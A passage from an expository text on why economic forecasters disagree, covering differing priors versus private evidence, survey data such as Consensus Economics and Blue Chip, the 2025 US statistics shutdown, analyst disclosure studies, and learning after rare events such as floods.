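The forecasters also showed no sign of converging over the 18 years. New arrivals don't seem to be the explanation, because the spread is very similar with or without them. Nor does experience bring people together. When Patton and Timmermann split the panel by the number of forecasts each member had submitted, the two halves disagreed among themselves almost equally, and the more experienced half disagreed slightly more about inflation. (As they admit, this is a crude measure, because someone new to the survey may have been forecasting for decades.)

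Patton and Timmermann explain how disagreement can last by citing an early version of the theorem about doubtful signals, from *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006). A simpler reason may be that 18 years is a short time in which to learn an average. If growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the average of 18 independent years has a standard error of 0.35 points, which is close to the 0.38-point spread of long-run means that the model estimates for growth. Economists in 1991 also had data from earlier decades, but they could reasonably disagree about which of those decades still applied.

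In that case, "prior" is a loose name for what divides the forecasters. Patton and Timmermann say that differences in μᵢ might reflect different statistical models or different choices about how much past data to use after a change in the economy, and that their data cannot separate these possibilities. If one economist calculates the average from 1950 and another from 1985, they have the same data but have chosen different reference classes. In the theory, this is a difference of interpretation, which more data of the same kind may never remove.

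Lahiri and Sheng explicitly model forecasters who start with different priors and interpret new public information differently. Priors matter most at the longest horizons, so the way disagreement changes with the horizon helps to separate the two effects. Their forecasters revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule as the months pass. Patton and Timmermann did not model each person's learning this way because members came and went too often, and they use a fixed long-run mean with a shifting weight instead. Both teams conclude that forecasters fall back on their prior beliefs when the data are uninformative, but they differ over what else divides forecasters once better data arrive.

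### Disagreement in recessions

Patton and Timmermann also report that forecasters disagree more in bad times, and they connect this to scarce evidence. They cite theories in which economic activity generates information, so forecasters have fewer signals in a slump and must rely more on their priors.

The rise itself is well supported. They tracked the state of the economy with the default spread, the extra interest that companies with middling credit ratings pay over those with the highest. It ranged from 0.55 percentage points in the calmest years to 3.38 in December 2008. Their regression implies that doubling the spread raises the standard deviation of growth forecasts by about 16% and that of inflation forecasts by about 31%. A move from the calmest years to December 2008 would raise disagreement about growth by about half and double disagreement about inflation.

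Disagreement about growth also tends to be greater when the average growth forecast is low. The correlation is negative at 23 of the 24 horizons and significant (at the 10% level) at 14 of them, all 15 months or less. The link is weakest for the longest-range forecasts, which should depend most on priors. This may only be because the average long-range forecast moves too little to correlate strongly with anything.

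The claim that forecasters rely more on their priors in a recession rests on one parameter. Patton and Timmermann let κ² vary with the default spread, and a negative coefficient means that forecasters give more weight to their long-run means when the spread is high. For growth they estimate −4.45 with a standard error of 2.28, which is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Taken literally, this means that κ² falls to about a twentieth of its value when the default spread doubles, which is an enormous effect, but the estimate is very imprecise. For inflation the coefficient is positive, far from significant, and comes from a model that the data reject.

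Patton and Timmermann held constant both the spread of long-run means and the amount of private noise, so their model could attribute extra disagreement in a recession only to the weight on priors. They didn't let private noise vary because it had explained so little before. But forecasters might disagree more in a recession because they interpret the same bad news differently, and the model doesn't allow for that.

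The euro area's experience in 2009 is hard to reconcile with their explanation. If forecasters have nearly identical data-based forecasts, their disagreement is greatest when they ignore the data entirely, and it then equals the spread of their long-run means. Relying on priors can therefore raise disagreement about next year only to the level of disagreement about the distant future. But in 2009 the ECB's forecasters disagreed much more about growth one year ahead than five years ahead, so something other than their long-run means must have divided them. Short-range and long-range disagreement are also only weakly related in that survey. Binder and colleagues find that disagreement about growth one and two years ahead accounts for only 5% of the variation in disagreement five years ahead.

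Herbst and Winkler (2019), in *The Factor Structure of Disagreement*, found similar evidence in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters by examining which forecasts go together. Economists who expect both higher output and higher inflation than their colleagues probably disagree with them about demand, meaning how much households and businesses will spend. Disagreement about demand became particularly important in the Great Recession, and Herbst and Winkler estimate that it has no effect on the same people's long-run growth forecasts. It looks more like a dispute about the crisis than a return to old beliefs about average growth, although more than half of the disagreement in the survey doesn't fit any common pattern.

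Recessions seem to widen disagreement in other countries too. Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek (2009), in *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries*, measured disagreement by the interquartile range of Consensus Economics forecasts from October 1989 to October 2006. They approximated a constant 12-month horizon to remove the mechanical decline in disagreement within each year. Disagreement about real variables (GDP, consumption, investment and unemployment) was about 40% higher in recessions. It was 44% higher for GDP, although France was an exception to the pattern, and about 20% higher for inflation.

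These proportions don't match Patton and Timmermann's, in which bad times affect disagreement about inflation more than disagreement about growth. The two studies measure bad times differently, and the default spread peaked in 2008, after the G7 data end. Patton and Timmermann's sample also includes only two complete recessions, both short, and the first year of a third, so a single unusual episode could strongly affect the results.

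Dovern and colleagues don't try to identify what individual forecasters rely on, but two of their other results bear on it. Disagreement was higher when the economy was suffering larger lasting shocks, perhaps because forecasters had plenty of evidence but struggled to interpret it. Disagreement was lower in countries and periods with an independent central bank, by 35% for inflation and 41% for interest rates, but by only 5% to 20% for the real variables. A plausible reason for the difference is that a credible central bank gives everyone the same long-run figure for inflation, while no institution can do as much for growth. If so, experts can come to agree about the distant future by adopting a common prior, without learning more about it.

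### Near and distant forecasts made on the same day

The main challenge to Patton and Timmermann comes from a survey whose forecasts reach much further ahead. *Fundamental Disagreement* (Andrade, Crump and colleagues, 2013) uses the Blue Chip Financial Forecasts, a survey of about 50 banks, brokers and consultancies. Since 1986 the respondents have forecast the next few quarters and, twice a year, later periods, the furthest being an average for roughly six to eleven years ahead. The data run to 2013 and cover growth, inflation and the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US central bank controls. Disagreement here is the gap between the average of the ten highest forecasts and the average of the ten lowest.

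The forecasters disagreed at every horizon, but the pattern depended on what they were forecasting. For growth, disagreement was greatest about the near future and declined with distance. For inflation it was about the same at all horizons on average, though after about 2000 the near future became the more contentious. For the federal funds rate it increased with distance, from very little about the next quarter to a great deal about the long run. (The ECB's survey has a similar contrast, since its members usually disagree more about unemployment the further ahead they look.)

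The growth results seem to contradict Patton and Timmermann's, but the two surveys allow different comparisons. The Consensus Economics data show how disagreement about a single year changes as evidence comes in. A 24-month forecast and a one-month forecast of the same year are made 23 months apart, and the forecasters learned a lot in between. In the Blue Chip data, the same people forecast growth for next quarter and for ten years' time at about the same date. They have the same information for both forecasts, so the comparison is between questions that are easier or harder to answer with that information.

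For growth, the two comparisons lead to different conclusions about whether scarce evidence widens disagreement. Economists disagree less about growth in a given year as evidence about that year accumulates. But on any given day, they disagree less about growth in the distant future, where evidence is scarcest, than about growth next quarter.

Some of that second result may come from differences in the questions. The short-range forecasts are for growth in a single quarter, expressed at an annual rate, and the longest-range ones are for average growth over five years. Quarterly growth varies much more than a five-year average, so forecasters have more to disagree about. This wouldn't explain why the federal funds rate has the opposite pattern.

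Andrade and colleagues explain all three patterns without differing priors. In their model, forecasters share a correct understanding of how the economy works, but they can't directly observe its long-run growth rate or the long-run levels of inflation and interest rates, all of which drift slowly. They have to infer these from current data, and they don't all have the same data. In one version of the model, each forecaster sees noisy private readings. In the other, the readings are accurate but forecasters update only occasionally, with 13 out of 50 taking in the latest growth figure each quarter.

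Suppose one economist's sources suggest that the economy is growing at 3% and another's suggest 2%. Both know that most movements in growth are temporary, so each treats only a fifth of any surprise as lasting. They will disagree by one percentage point about current growth but by only 0.2 points about growth in ten years. Disagreement about the federal funds rate, by contrast, grows with the horizon. Everyone can look up today's rate, and it moves slowly, so they agree about next quarter. But the long-run rate depends on inflation and growth, so an economist who has inferred higher long-run inflation will also expect higher interest rates.

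The main difference between the two models is whether the economy has a fixed long-run average. Patton and Timmermann assume it does, so private evidence about today must stop mattering at long horizons, and only differing priors can explain disagreement there. Andrade and colleagues let the average drift, which makes private evidence about today also evidence about the distant future. When they remove the drift from their model, long-run disagreement disappears, as Patton and Timmermann's argument implies.

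Andrade and colleagues fitted the drifting model to disagreement one quarter ahead and to how much the average forecasts move over time. The model also does well on disagreement at longer horizons, which they did not use to fit it. As the horizon lengthens, the model's disagreement falls for growth, stays nearly flat for inflation and rises for the federal funds rate. However, they set the forecasters' starting beliefs to match the disagreement in the March 1986 survey. When they ran the simulation for twice as long and discarded the first half, long-run disagreement was slightly lower but the patterns hardly changed.

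The model does much worse at explaining how disagreement changes over time. Actual disagreement about the medium and long run varies far more from year to year than either version of the model predicts. In the version with private noise, disagreement would not vary at all if there were enough forecasters. The version with infrequent updating comes closer at short horizons, because after a large shock, forecasters who have updated disagree with those who haven't. This could explain part of the rise in disagreement during recessions, but it leaves most of the variation in long-run disagreement unexplained.

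### Telling the two explanations apart

Andrade and colleagues argue that forecasters with fixed and different priors should differ in accuracy, because some priors are closer to the truth. Other researchers have repeatedly found that no individual consistently beats the average forecast. This is a fair objection to fixed priors, but such differences in accuracy would be hard to detect. Suppose two-year growth forecasts typically miss by 1.5 percentage points. A forecaster whose long-run mean is 0.4 points too high will have an average squared error only about 7% larger than that of a colleague with the correct mean. With one outcome a year, the difference would take a very long time to notice.

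A better test is how long individuals stay optimistic or pessimistic. If each forecaster has a fixed long-run mean, her position relative to the others should be as predictable after ten years as after one. If forecasters share a model and differ only in the evidence they have seen, their differences should fade, perhaps slowly, as new evidence replaces the old.

Patton and Timmermann's figures cover only one year at a time, and a 66% chance of remaining an optimist fits either explanation. The explanations predict different results over longer periods. If a forecaster's position next year depends only on her position this year, the one-year figures imply that about 40% of long-range growth optimists will be in the top third five years later, which is not much better than chance. If forecasters' means are fixed, the figure should still be near 66%.

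Herbst and Winkler's data also cover forecasts for the next ten years, and the results have the same ambiguity. They calculated the correlation between each forecaster's distance from the average forecast in one round and the same forecaster's distance in the next. For growth, the correlation is 0.52 for forecasts of the coming four quarters and 0.85 for forecasts of the next ten years. For inflation, the figures are 0.47 and 0.79. Fixed priors would explain why long-run differences last longer, but so would a slowly drifting economy. A gap that shrinks to 85% of its size each round is still about a fifth of its original size after ten rounds, whereas with fixed priors some of the gap would never go away. The correlation between neighbouring rounds can't distinguish these two cases.

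The Blue Chip data also can't show whether the same institutions are always at the top, because they contain only the averages of the ten highest and ten lowest long-run answers. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies its members by number, so researchers could follow them for a decade or more. The records would have many gaps, since many of the 583 people who have taken part did so intermittently.

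Forecasters can read each other's work, which is some evidence that they disagree because of different priors or interpretations. Consensus Economics publishes its panel's forecasts every month, and by Aumann's argument an economist who thought her colleagues had the same model and only different evidence should move towards their forecasts. Andrade and colleagues leave this out of their model. They expect that their results would hold if forecasters could see one another's past forecasts, perhaps with noisier private readings, but they do not test this. Their best defence is probably that busy institutions don't process everything they could read, which is also the reason Andrade and colleagues give for infrequent updating.

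Three of the four later co-wrote a paper that does allow for different beliefs. In *Fundamental Disagreement about Monetary Policy and the Term Structure of Interest Rates*, Cao, Crump and colleagues use individual forecasts to model bond investors who disagree about the long-run level of interest rates. Their model fits both US government bond prices and the interest rate paths that different groups of investors expect. It doesn't refute the earlier explanation, since investors might have formed those beliefs from different evidence.

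## Forecasts when data are missing or withheld

Forecasts for next quarter and for ten years ahead differ in other ways besides the evidence available. A cleaner test would ask forecasters the same question with less data. Something close to that happened in the United States in autumn 2025, when Congress failed to fund the federal government, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which measures employment and prices, mostly stopped work for 43 days.

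### The US statistics gap of 2025

The shutdown ran from 1 October to 12 November. BLS's *Revised news release dates following the 2025 lapse in appropriations* shows that the September jobs report came out on 20 November instead of 3 October. BLS cancelled the October jobs report and the October consumer price index (CPI). It published November's jobs report 11 days late, on 16 December, and November's CPI eight days late, on 18 December. Both series returned to their normal schedule in January.

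BLS collected October 2025 payroll data from employers late and published it with November's. But it never carried out October's survey of consumer prices or its household survey, which supplies the unemployment rate, so the US has no official unemployment rate for that October.

Forecasts of monthly job growth allow a rough comparison between predictions made with and without a full set of official data. The same 21 banks forecast the September and November figures in two 2025 editions of a preview for the financial news service MNI. Harrison (2025), in *U.S. Payrolls Preview*, notes that nearly all of the September forecasts were unchanged since before 3 October, so the banks made those with a full set of official data. Harrison collected the November forecasts in mid-December, along with 13 of the banks' forecasts for October. The measures of spread below are based on these forecasts.

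| Job growth (thousands) | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 21 | 13 | 21 |
| Median forecast | 60 | −25 | 50 |
| High-low range | 125 | 185 | 95 |
| Standard deviation | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| Interquartile range | 25 | 70 | 25 |
| First published figure | 119 | −105 | 64 |

The standard deviation of the banks' forecasts was slightly lower for November than for September, but only because of Scotiabank. It expected a loss of 20,000 jobs in September, while every other bank forecast a gain of at least 30,000. Without Scotiabank, the standard deviation rises from 21,000 in September to 24,000 in November. The interquartile range is the same in both months, so disagreement probably changed little.

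A different survey appears to show a large increase in the spread of forecasts. CME Group's *US*, a summary of the jobs report, gives the range in a poll by the data firm Econoday as 30,000 to 75,000 for September and −20,000 to 100,000 for November, which is more than twice as wide. However, five of the 21 banks were outside Econoday's September range, so the poll either left them out or dropped extreme answers. The survey is weak evidence against the banks' figures because it compares high-low ranges from a panel whose membership may have changed.

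The banks disagreed much more about October than about the other months, and missing statistics don't seem to be the reason. More than 150,000 federal employees had accepted an offer to resign and be paid for some months longer, and most left the payroll at the end of September. The banks had to guess how many of these departures would show up in October. Their forecasts for the change in government jobs ran from −135,000 to −15,000 for October, compared with −25,000 to +15,000 for November, while the range for private jobs was about the same in both months. The resignations would probably have divided the banks even if BLS had stayed open.

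Forecasts of the unemployment rate are a better test, because the banks did have less evidence than usual for November, when the latest rate they knew was two months old instead of one. For September, 19 of them expected 4.3% and two expected 4.2%. For November, seven expected 4.4%, twelve 4.5% and two 4.6%, so the standard deviation doubled from 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points. Some increase makes sense, because if monthly changes are independent, the standard deviation of the change over two months is about 1.4 times that over one. But rounding exaggerates the increase. September's rate before rounding was 4.44%, so two banks that expected almost no change by November could have written 4.4% and 4.5%. August's was 4.32%, so a similar difference between forecasts for September would have disappeared when both banks rounded to 4.3%.

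### Agreement on the wrong figure

The price forecasts for November were close together and badly wrong. *U.S. CPI Preview* (Harrison and Cooper, 2025) quotes forecasts from eight banks for core inflation, which excludes food and energy. The banks' forecasts for the average monthly rise in core prices over October and November ranged from 0.21% to 0.29%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points. The median of the ten forecasts given to enough decimal places was 0.24%. September's figure was 0.23%, so the typical forecast was for almost no change in the monthly rate.

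MNI's *US DATA* reports that core prices in November were 2.63% higher than a year earlier, while the median forecast was 2.98%. Forecasters already knew the figures up to September, so nearly all of this error must come from their estimates for October and November. The error averages about 0.17 points a month, around six times the standard deviation of their forecasts. Greenleaf Trust (2025), an investment firm, reports that overall inflation was also below every estimate.

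The forecasters may have predicted prices correctly but not the published statistic. BLS explains in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* that it filled the gap by carrying old figures forward. For most goods and services, it treated October's prices as equal to September's. This has little effect on the measured two-month change, because the comparison with November picks up the whole change.

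Rents were different because BLS surveys each group of homes only every six months. It carried October's rents forward from April, which left the rent index unchanged that month. It then calculated November's rise as usual, by taking one sixth (strictly, the sixth root) of the rise in another group's rents since May. If rents were rising by 0.3% a month, the index should have risen by 0.6% over the two months but would have risen by only 0.3%. The missing rise would not appear in the index until April 2026, when BLS surveyed the October group again.

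BLS also began collecting November's prices on the 14th, so it caught more of the late-November sales than it normally would. Several banks expected this, and Goldman Sachs lowered its forecast by 0.04 points to allow for it. The treatment of rents was harder to predict. Two days before the release, analysts at Nomura still thought BLS might estimate October's rents.

The shutdown doesn't isolate the effect of scarce evidence, because it both took away a month of data and changed how BLS calculated the figure the banks were trying to predict. The jobs data had a milder version of the problem. Mutikani (2025), in *US job growth beats expectations in November; unemployment rate at 4.6%*, reports that BLS changed the weights in its household survey and warned of slightly higher variances than usual. The price forecasts recovered quickly once BLS was collecting data normally. Daily Sabah's *US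 consumer prices rise 2.7% in December* (2026) reports a rise of 0.3% for that month, which matched what economists had told Reuters they expected, although a correct consensus doesn't show how far apart the individual forecasts were.

### Why the gap did so little

Forecasters with decades of monthly data lost little when one month was missing, and they also had substitutes. The payroll company ADP publishes its own employment figures, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimates current unemployment, and state governments kept reporting unemployment benefit claims. All the banks could see these figures, and shared evidence tends to keep forecasts close to one another, whether or not the evidence is good. Jefferies told its clients that it could forecast most parts of the October CPI without government data. It was less comfortable with its November forecast, which it called "a forecast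 based on a forecast", because it would normally have started from the published October figure.

The substitutes were not very good. ADP estimated that private employers had cut 29,000 jobs in September, but BLS later reported that they had added 97,000. Katharine Abraham, a former head of BLS, told MNI that private sources cover only part of the economy and rely on official figures as benchmarks. If the official figures had stopped for two years, there would have been nothing to correct the private estimates against, and forecasters might have disagreed about which to believe. The gap lasted 43 days, which is too short to show whether they would have.

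Prediction markets also show what people expect from a single release. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) uses prices from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as monthly inflation exceeding 0.3%. If a contract that pays one dollar when inflation exceeds 0.2% costs 70 cents, and the same contract for 0.3% costs 40 cents, the prices imply about a 30% chance of inflation between 0.2% and 0.3%. Prices at several thresholds yield a probability distribution. Across 46 CPI releases, the distribution's standard deviation was typically about 0.1 percentage points and tended to shrink as the release date approached.

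The width of such a distribution mixes individual uncertainty with disagreement among traders, much as a survey's pooled distribution does. Angelini finds that it is wider when professional forecasters disagree more, as measured by the range between the highest and lowest forecasts in the Reuters poll. It also tends to be wider after a surprise. When the previous release missed the Reuters consensus by 0.1 points, the standard deviation is about 0.009 points higher, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The same surprises have almost no effect on the gap between the market's average and the consensus. These estimates pool 79 releases of the CPI and core CPI, so they don't measure the effect of one missing month, but they suggest that a shock like November's mostly makes people less sure and leaves their central forecast close to everyone else's.

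### Companies that disclose more

Some companies disclose far more than others, and several analysts forecast each company's earnings, so companies provide many more cases to study than a single shutdown. In *Corporate Disclosure Policy and Analyst Behavior*, Lang and Lundholm (1996) used ratings by committees of financial analysts of how informative companies' disclosures were. Companies with better ratings attracted more analysts, and those analysts' earnings forecasts were more accurate and closer together.

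This fits the idea that scarce evidence widens disagreement, but the companies chose how much to disclose. A company with steady earnings is easy to forecast however little it publishes, and its managers may also be more willing to talk. The analysts who rated the companies may have favored those whose results had not proved their forecasts badly wrong. Lang and Lundholm's comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of having little evidence from the effect of facing a hard question.

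It also doesn't show what kind of evidence the analysts were getting. Barron, Kim, Lim and Stevens (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, provide a way to find out. In their model, every analyst has the same shared information, with precision h, and a private signal with precision s. As with the engineers who shared a prior but used separate instruments, only the private errors make the analysts disagree. These cancel out in the average forecast of a large panel, which is left with the shared error. So:

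variance of the forecasts = s / (h + s)²

squared error of the average forecast = h / (h + s)²

The two add up to 1/(h + s), which is each analyst's own uncertainty, and the squared error's share of that total is h/(h + s), the fraction of an analyst's information that is shared. A researcher who knows how much analysts disagree and how wrong their average tends to be can therefore work out both h and s. (With N analysts, the average still contains a little private error, so one first subtracts the variance of the forecasts divided by N from the squared error.)

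The method needs many outcomes. Applied to the 21 banks' payroll forecasts one month at a time, it implies that 83% of their information was shared in September and 3% in November. The figures differ because the average forecast was far too low in September and happened to be nearly right in November, not because the banks shared less information.

In this model, a new disclosure can raise or lower disagreement, depending on whether it adds to analysts' shared or private evidence. Suppose h and s are both 1, which makes the standard deviation of the forecasts 0.5. If a company publishes a sales figure that everybody reads the same way, and this raises h to 3, the standard deviation falls to 0.25. Suppose instead that h is 1 and s is 0.2, and the company publishes 300 pages of accounts that each analyst must study separately. If that raises s to 1 and leaves h alone, the standard deviation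 rises from 0.37 to 0.5, even though every analyst knows more. This is the rising side of the hump that private evidence produces. The model leaves out the possibility that analysts may read the same page differently, as Kandel and Pearson found with earnings announcements.

Changes in the law get around the problem that companies choose their own disclosure. In October 2000, American regulators brought in Regulation Fair Disclosure, which stopped companies from giving important information to favoured analysts before the public had it. *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information* (Bailey, Li and colleagues, 2003) found that analysts disagreed more afterwards. Analysts may have heard much the same story in private briefings, and then had to replace it with their own research. But share prices were falling and a recession was approaching, so earnings had probably become harder to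 forecast as well.

Byard, Li and Yu (2011) had a better comparison in *The Effect of Mandatory IFRS Adoption on Financial Analysts' Information Environment*. In 2005 the European Union required listed companies to adopt a common set of international accounting standards. Some companies were already using them voluntarily, so they faced the same economy but did not have to change standards. Relative to this group, analysts' disagreement fell for companies that had to switch, but only in countries that enforced the rules strictly and whose old standards had been very different from the new ones.

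This is fairly good evidence that better public information can bring experts' forecasts closer together. The evidence is imperfect because accounting standards also determine how a company calculates its earnings. As with the CPI in November 2025, the rule changed both the evidence forecasters had and the number they were forecasting.

### Countries with good and bad statistics

If reliable data reduce disagreement, forecasters should also disagree less about countries with good official statistics. Akbari (2025), in *Economic Forecast Disagreement and Equity Pricing*, uses monthly Consensus Economics forecasts, which could test this, to build an index of disagreement for each of 24 OECD markets. But he built the index to explain share returns, and his method removes the differences in countries' usual levels of disagreement. He measures how far disagreement in each country departs from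 what its own recent past would predict, then standardises the result. A country whose forecasters always disagree widely could therefore have the same index as one whose forecasters hardly disagree at all.

Even with the raw figures, volatility would make it hard to judge the quality of a country's data from how much forecasters disagree. Suppose two countries have equally good statistics, so that each forecaster's own reading of the data has a precision of 1 in both, but the standard deviation of growth is twice as large in the second. The forecasters' shared prior then has a precision of 1 in the first country and 0.25 in the second. By the formula above, the standard deviation of their forecasts is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second. If the volatile country also had a weak statistical office, people could easily blame the office for disagreement that volatility caused.

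The price forecasts made after the shutdown show how strong this effect can be. Harrison and Cooper report six analysts' forecasts for used-car prices, which ranged from −0.2% to 1.0% a month, although auction prices were available throughout the shutdown. Their forecasts for owners' equivalent rent (what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes) ranged only from 0.12% to 0.30%, although BLS had collected no rents in October. The analysts disagreed far more about used cars, despite having better current evidence about them, because used-car prices change faster than rents.

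Dividing forecasters' disagreement about each country by the volatility of its economy would help a little, but volatility is hard to measure where the statistics are bad. It would be better to follow one country through a change in the quality of its data and compare it with similar countries whose data quality stayed the same, as Byard and colleagues did with companies. But other things usually change at the same time, since a government may be most tempted to tamper with its inflation figures when inflation is already out of control.

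## How disasters and other salient events change forecasts

Losing a month of data hardly divided forecasters who had decades of it, but a single new observation of a rare event can divide experts sharply. Suppose two engineers both put the yearly risk of a major accident at a certain type of plant at 0.1%. The first is about as confident as if she had 1,000 years of records containing one accident. The second is only as confident as if he had 100 years of records containing a tenth of an accident. Nobody could observe a tenth of an accident, but the figure describes a weakly held belief well enough. If an accident happens in the next year of records, the first engineer's estimate should rise to about 0.2% and the second's to about 1.1%.

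Statisticians often represent such beliefs with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), where a works like a count of years with an accident and b like a count of years without one. The estimated yearly risk is a/(a + b). The first engineer's prior is Beta(1, 999) and the second's is Beta(0.1, 99.9), so both start at 0.1%. Each new year adds one to the matching count. After one year with an accident, the first engineer's estimate rises to 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, and the second's rises to 1.1/101, or about 1.1%.

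| | First engineer | Second engineer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |
| Just after it | 0.20% | 1.09% | 5.5 |
| After 10 quiet years | 0.20% | 0.99% | 5.0 |
| After 100 quiet years | 0.18% | 0.55% | 3.0 |
| After 999 quiet years | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1 |

As in the earlier example of the sinking dam, shared evidence created a disagreement because equal estimates had hidden a difference in confidence. A survey that asked only for the estimates would have missed that difference, but one that asked for whole distributions would have found standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. In fact, those widths determine how far each engineer moves. Whatever the shape of a person's prior, one event in one year changes the estimate as follows:

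new estimate = old estimate + (variance of the prior / old estimate)

The second engineer reacts more strongly because he has less to go on, so any evidence moves him further, and not because he is prone to worry. If 100 years had passed without an accident, his estimate would have dropped to 0.05% and his colleague's only to 0.09%. Quiet years are weak evidence about a rare event, so the two don't agree again until 999 of them have passed. By then the plants' record is one accident in 1,000 years, which matches what both engineers believed at the start.

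### Growth forecasts after September 2001

Economists were already forecasting US growth for 2002 when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place. Patton and Timmermann (2007), in the working paper *How Quickly is Macroeconomic Uncertainty Resolved?*, trace the Consensus Economics forecasts month by month. The average forecast was 3.5% in January 2001 and 2.7% at the beginning of September. It fell to 1.2% in October, the largest one-month revision in more than a decade, and to 0.8% in November.

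The spread of the forecasts also rose, from about 0.7 percentage points before the attacks to about 1.6 from October to December, and then returned to normal. The paper doesn't specify how it measures spread. If the figures are standard deviations, disagreement more than doubled, but if they are variances, the standard deviation rose by only about half. The approaching target year can't explain the rise, because the spread of growth forecasts is normally about the same 12 and 18 months ahead.

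An event can make evidence scarce by making existing data less relevant. After the September 2001 attacks, economists' earlier data were less relevant to the next year's growth. Forecasters had to judge how far frightened consumers and companies would cut their spending, with hardly any precedents to guide them. By January they had several months of figures on what people had actually done, which is probably why their disagreement faded so quickly.

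The average forecast took longer to recover. It rose by 1.7 points between January and April 2002, and growth for the year was just under 2.5%. The forecast made shortly before the attacks was about 0.2 points too high, while November's was nearly 1.7 points too low. For a few months, the attacks made the panel more divided and less accurate, though the economists weren't necessarily unreasonable, since a worse outcome was possible.

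This is only one episode, and the United States was already in recession. Forecasters tend to disagree more in recessions anyway, and the 2007 paper doesn't settle why. In its model, forecasters' beliefs about long-run growth diverge when the default spread is high, whereas in the published version forecasters rely on those beliefs more. The evidence for the 2007 mechanism is significant only at the 10% level.

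The movement of the average in 2001 partly fits a more general pattern. In *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020) find that after a shock to the whole economy, expectations react too little at first and then overshoot. The best explanation, they argue, is that information is dispersed, so news reaches the average forecast gradually, and that people tend to project recent developments too far ahead. In 2001 most of the adjustment came within a month, so any initial underreaction was brief, but the average clearly overshot. The date of a survey could therefore greatly affect its results even if everybody eventually drew the same conclusion.

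### Attention and disruption

A shock can also reduce disagreement by making forecasters all check the news at once. Suppose that forecasters update only occasionally, as in one version of Andrade and colleagues' model. The economy has slowed, and half of a panel has noticed and expects growth of 2%, while the other half still expects 3%, so the standard deviation of their forecasts is half a percentage point. If a hurricane then makes everyone check the latest figures and they all settle on 1.8%, the disagreement disappears, even though the hurricane was bad news.

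Forecasters who were paying attention all along share the same figures before and after the hurricane, so it mainly gives them a new question on which they can disagree, which is how much damage it will do. The same disaster could narrow the spread among inattentive forecasters, who have to catch up on those figures, and widen it among attentive ones. Specialists who follow their subject every day should be closer to the attentive group, so a vivid event is less likely to reduce disagreement among them than among busy generalists.

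A disaster may also disrupt the work of forecasters who live through it. Mao and colleagues studied 2,280 analysts who made 30,270 earnings forecasts around 22 American disasters between 1996 and 2011 (summarised in Temple University, 2025). They compared how errors changed among analysts in the affected areas and among analysts elsewhere. For three months after a disaster, the affected analysts' errors were 6% larger, although they issued forecasts as often as before.

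This effect is too small to explain much disagreement. Even if all of an analyst's error were private, making it 6% larger would increase the spread within the affected group by only 6%, and the increase would be smaller in any wider panel that included unaffected analysts. The big changes after a disaster must come mainly from what people think it implies about the future.

### Flood insurance and short memories

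Beliefs about a disaster are hard to track for long with surveys, because panels change and the questions rarely concern the disaster itself. Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, instead used purchases of flood insurance, with data on about 27 million annual policies in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and 643 floods that the president declared disasters. These purchases reflect homeowners' decisions rather than experts' probabilities. However, the federal government sets premiums nationally and doesn't raise them for homes that have flooded, so a jump in sales after a flood isn't a response to price.

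Gallagher compared each community's insurance in the years around a flood with its insurance in the year before the flood, adjusting for statewide changes in each year. The number of policies per person was 8% higher than in the year before the flood during the flood year, and 9% higher a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. If the community flooded again, the same rise and decline followed.

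Homeowners who weighed every year of the flood record equally would still estimate a higher risk years after a new flood than if it hadn't happened. Suppose two towns have each flooded five times in 50 years, and one floods again in year 51. A simple count then puts the yearly risk at 6/51, or 11.8%, in that town and 5/51, or 9.8%, in the other. After ten more years without a flood in either, the estimates are 6/61, or 9.8%, and 5/61, or 8.2%. The first is still 20% higher than the second, because a flood ten years ago counts as much as one last year. But in Gallagher's data, the corresponding difference in insurance fades away. He also simulated homeowners who learned from 50 years of floods, and their changing estimates couldn't reproduce the pattern of purchases.

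Gallagher considers two main explanations. One is that people learn from experience in a roughly Bayesian way but forget old floods or never knew about them. The other is that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called availability. Under both, insurance rises after a flood and declines as the memory fades, so the timing alone doesn't show which is right.

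Insurance purchases across television markets give some support to the availability explanation. Communities that did not flood also bought more flood insurance when they shared a local television market with a flooded community. Their increase was a third as large as in the flooded communities, and it lasted six years. Local stations ran three times as many stories about flooding when there was a declared flood in their market. After Gallagher controlled for shared television markets, living close to the flood made little difference. Communities that had not flooded also did not react more when the flooded community had a flood history very similar to their own, although a careful learner would treat that flood as much better evidence.

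The cost of a flood seems to matter less than the availability heuristic would suggest. Insurance take-up rose by about the same amount after floods above and below the median cost, even though a ruinous flood should be easier to recall than a minor one. The median cost was about $20 per resident of the affected counties, and the costliest flood came to more than $12,000 per resident. Perhaps any flood that leads the local news is memorable enough, but in that case vividness can't explain much about who buys insurance and who doesn't.

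A comparison with cancer also supports forgetting as the explanation. Gallagher cites a study by Davis of how people reacted when a cluster of cancer cases became public, in which a model of learners who use all the available information did fit the data. Gallagher thinks the results may differ because all the cancer cases occurred within three years, while floods are spread over several decades. A cancer cluster is surely at least as vivid as a flood, so if vividness were the whole explanation, we would expect people to overreact to both.

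Forgetting isn't a complete explanation either, because homeowners can learn their risk without remembering past floods. Detailed maps summarise the risk to each property, communities must display them in public, and homebuyers in the highest-risk zones receive flood documents with their purchase. Homeowners must be ignoring this information or giving it less weight than their own experience.

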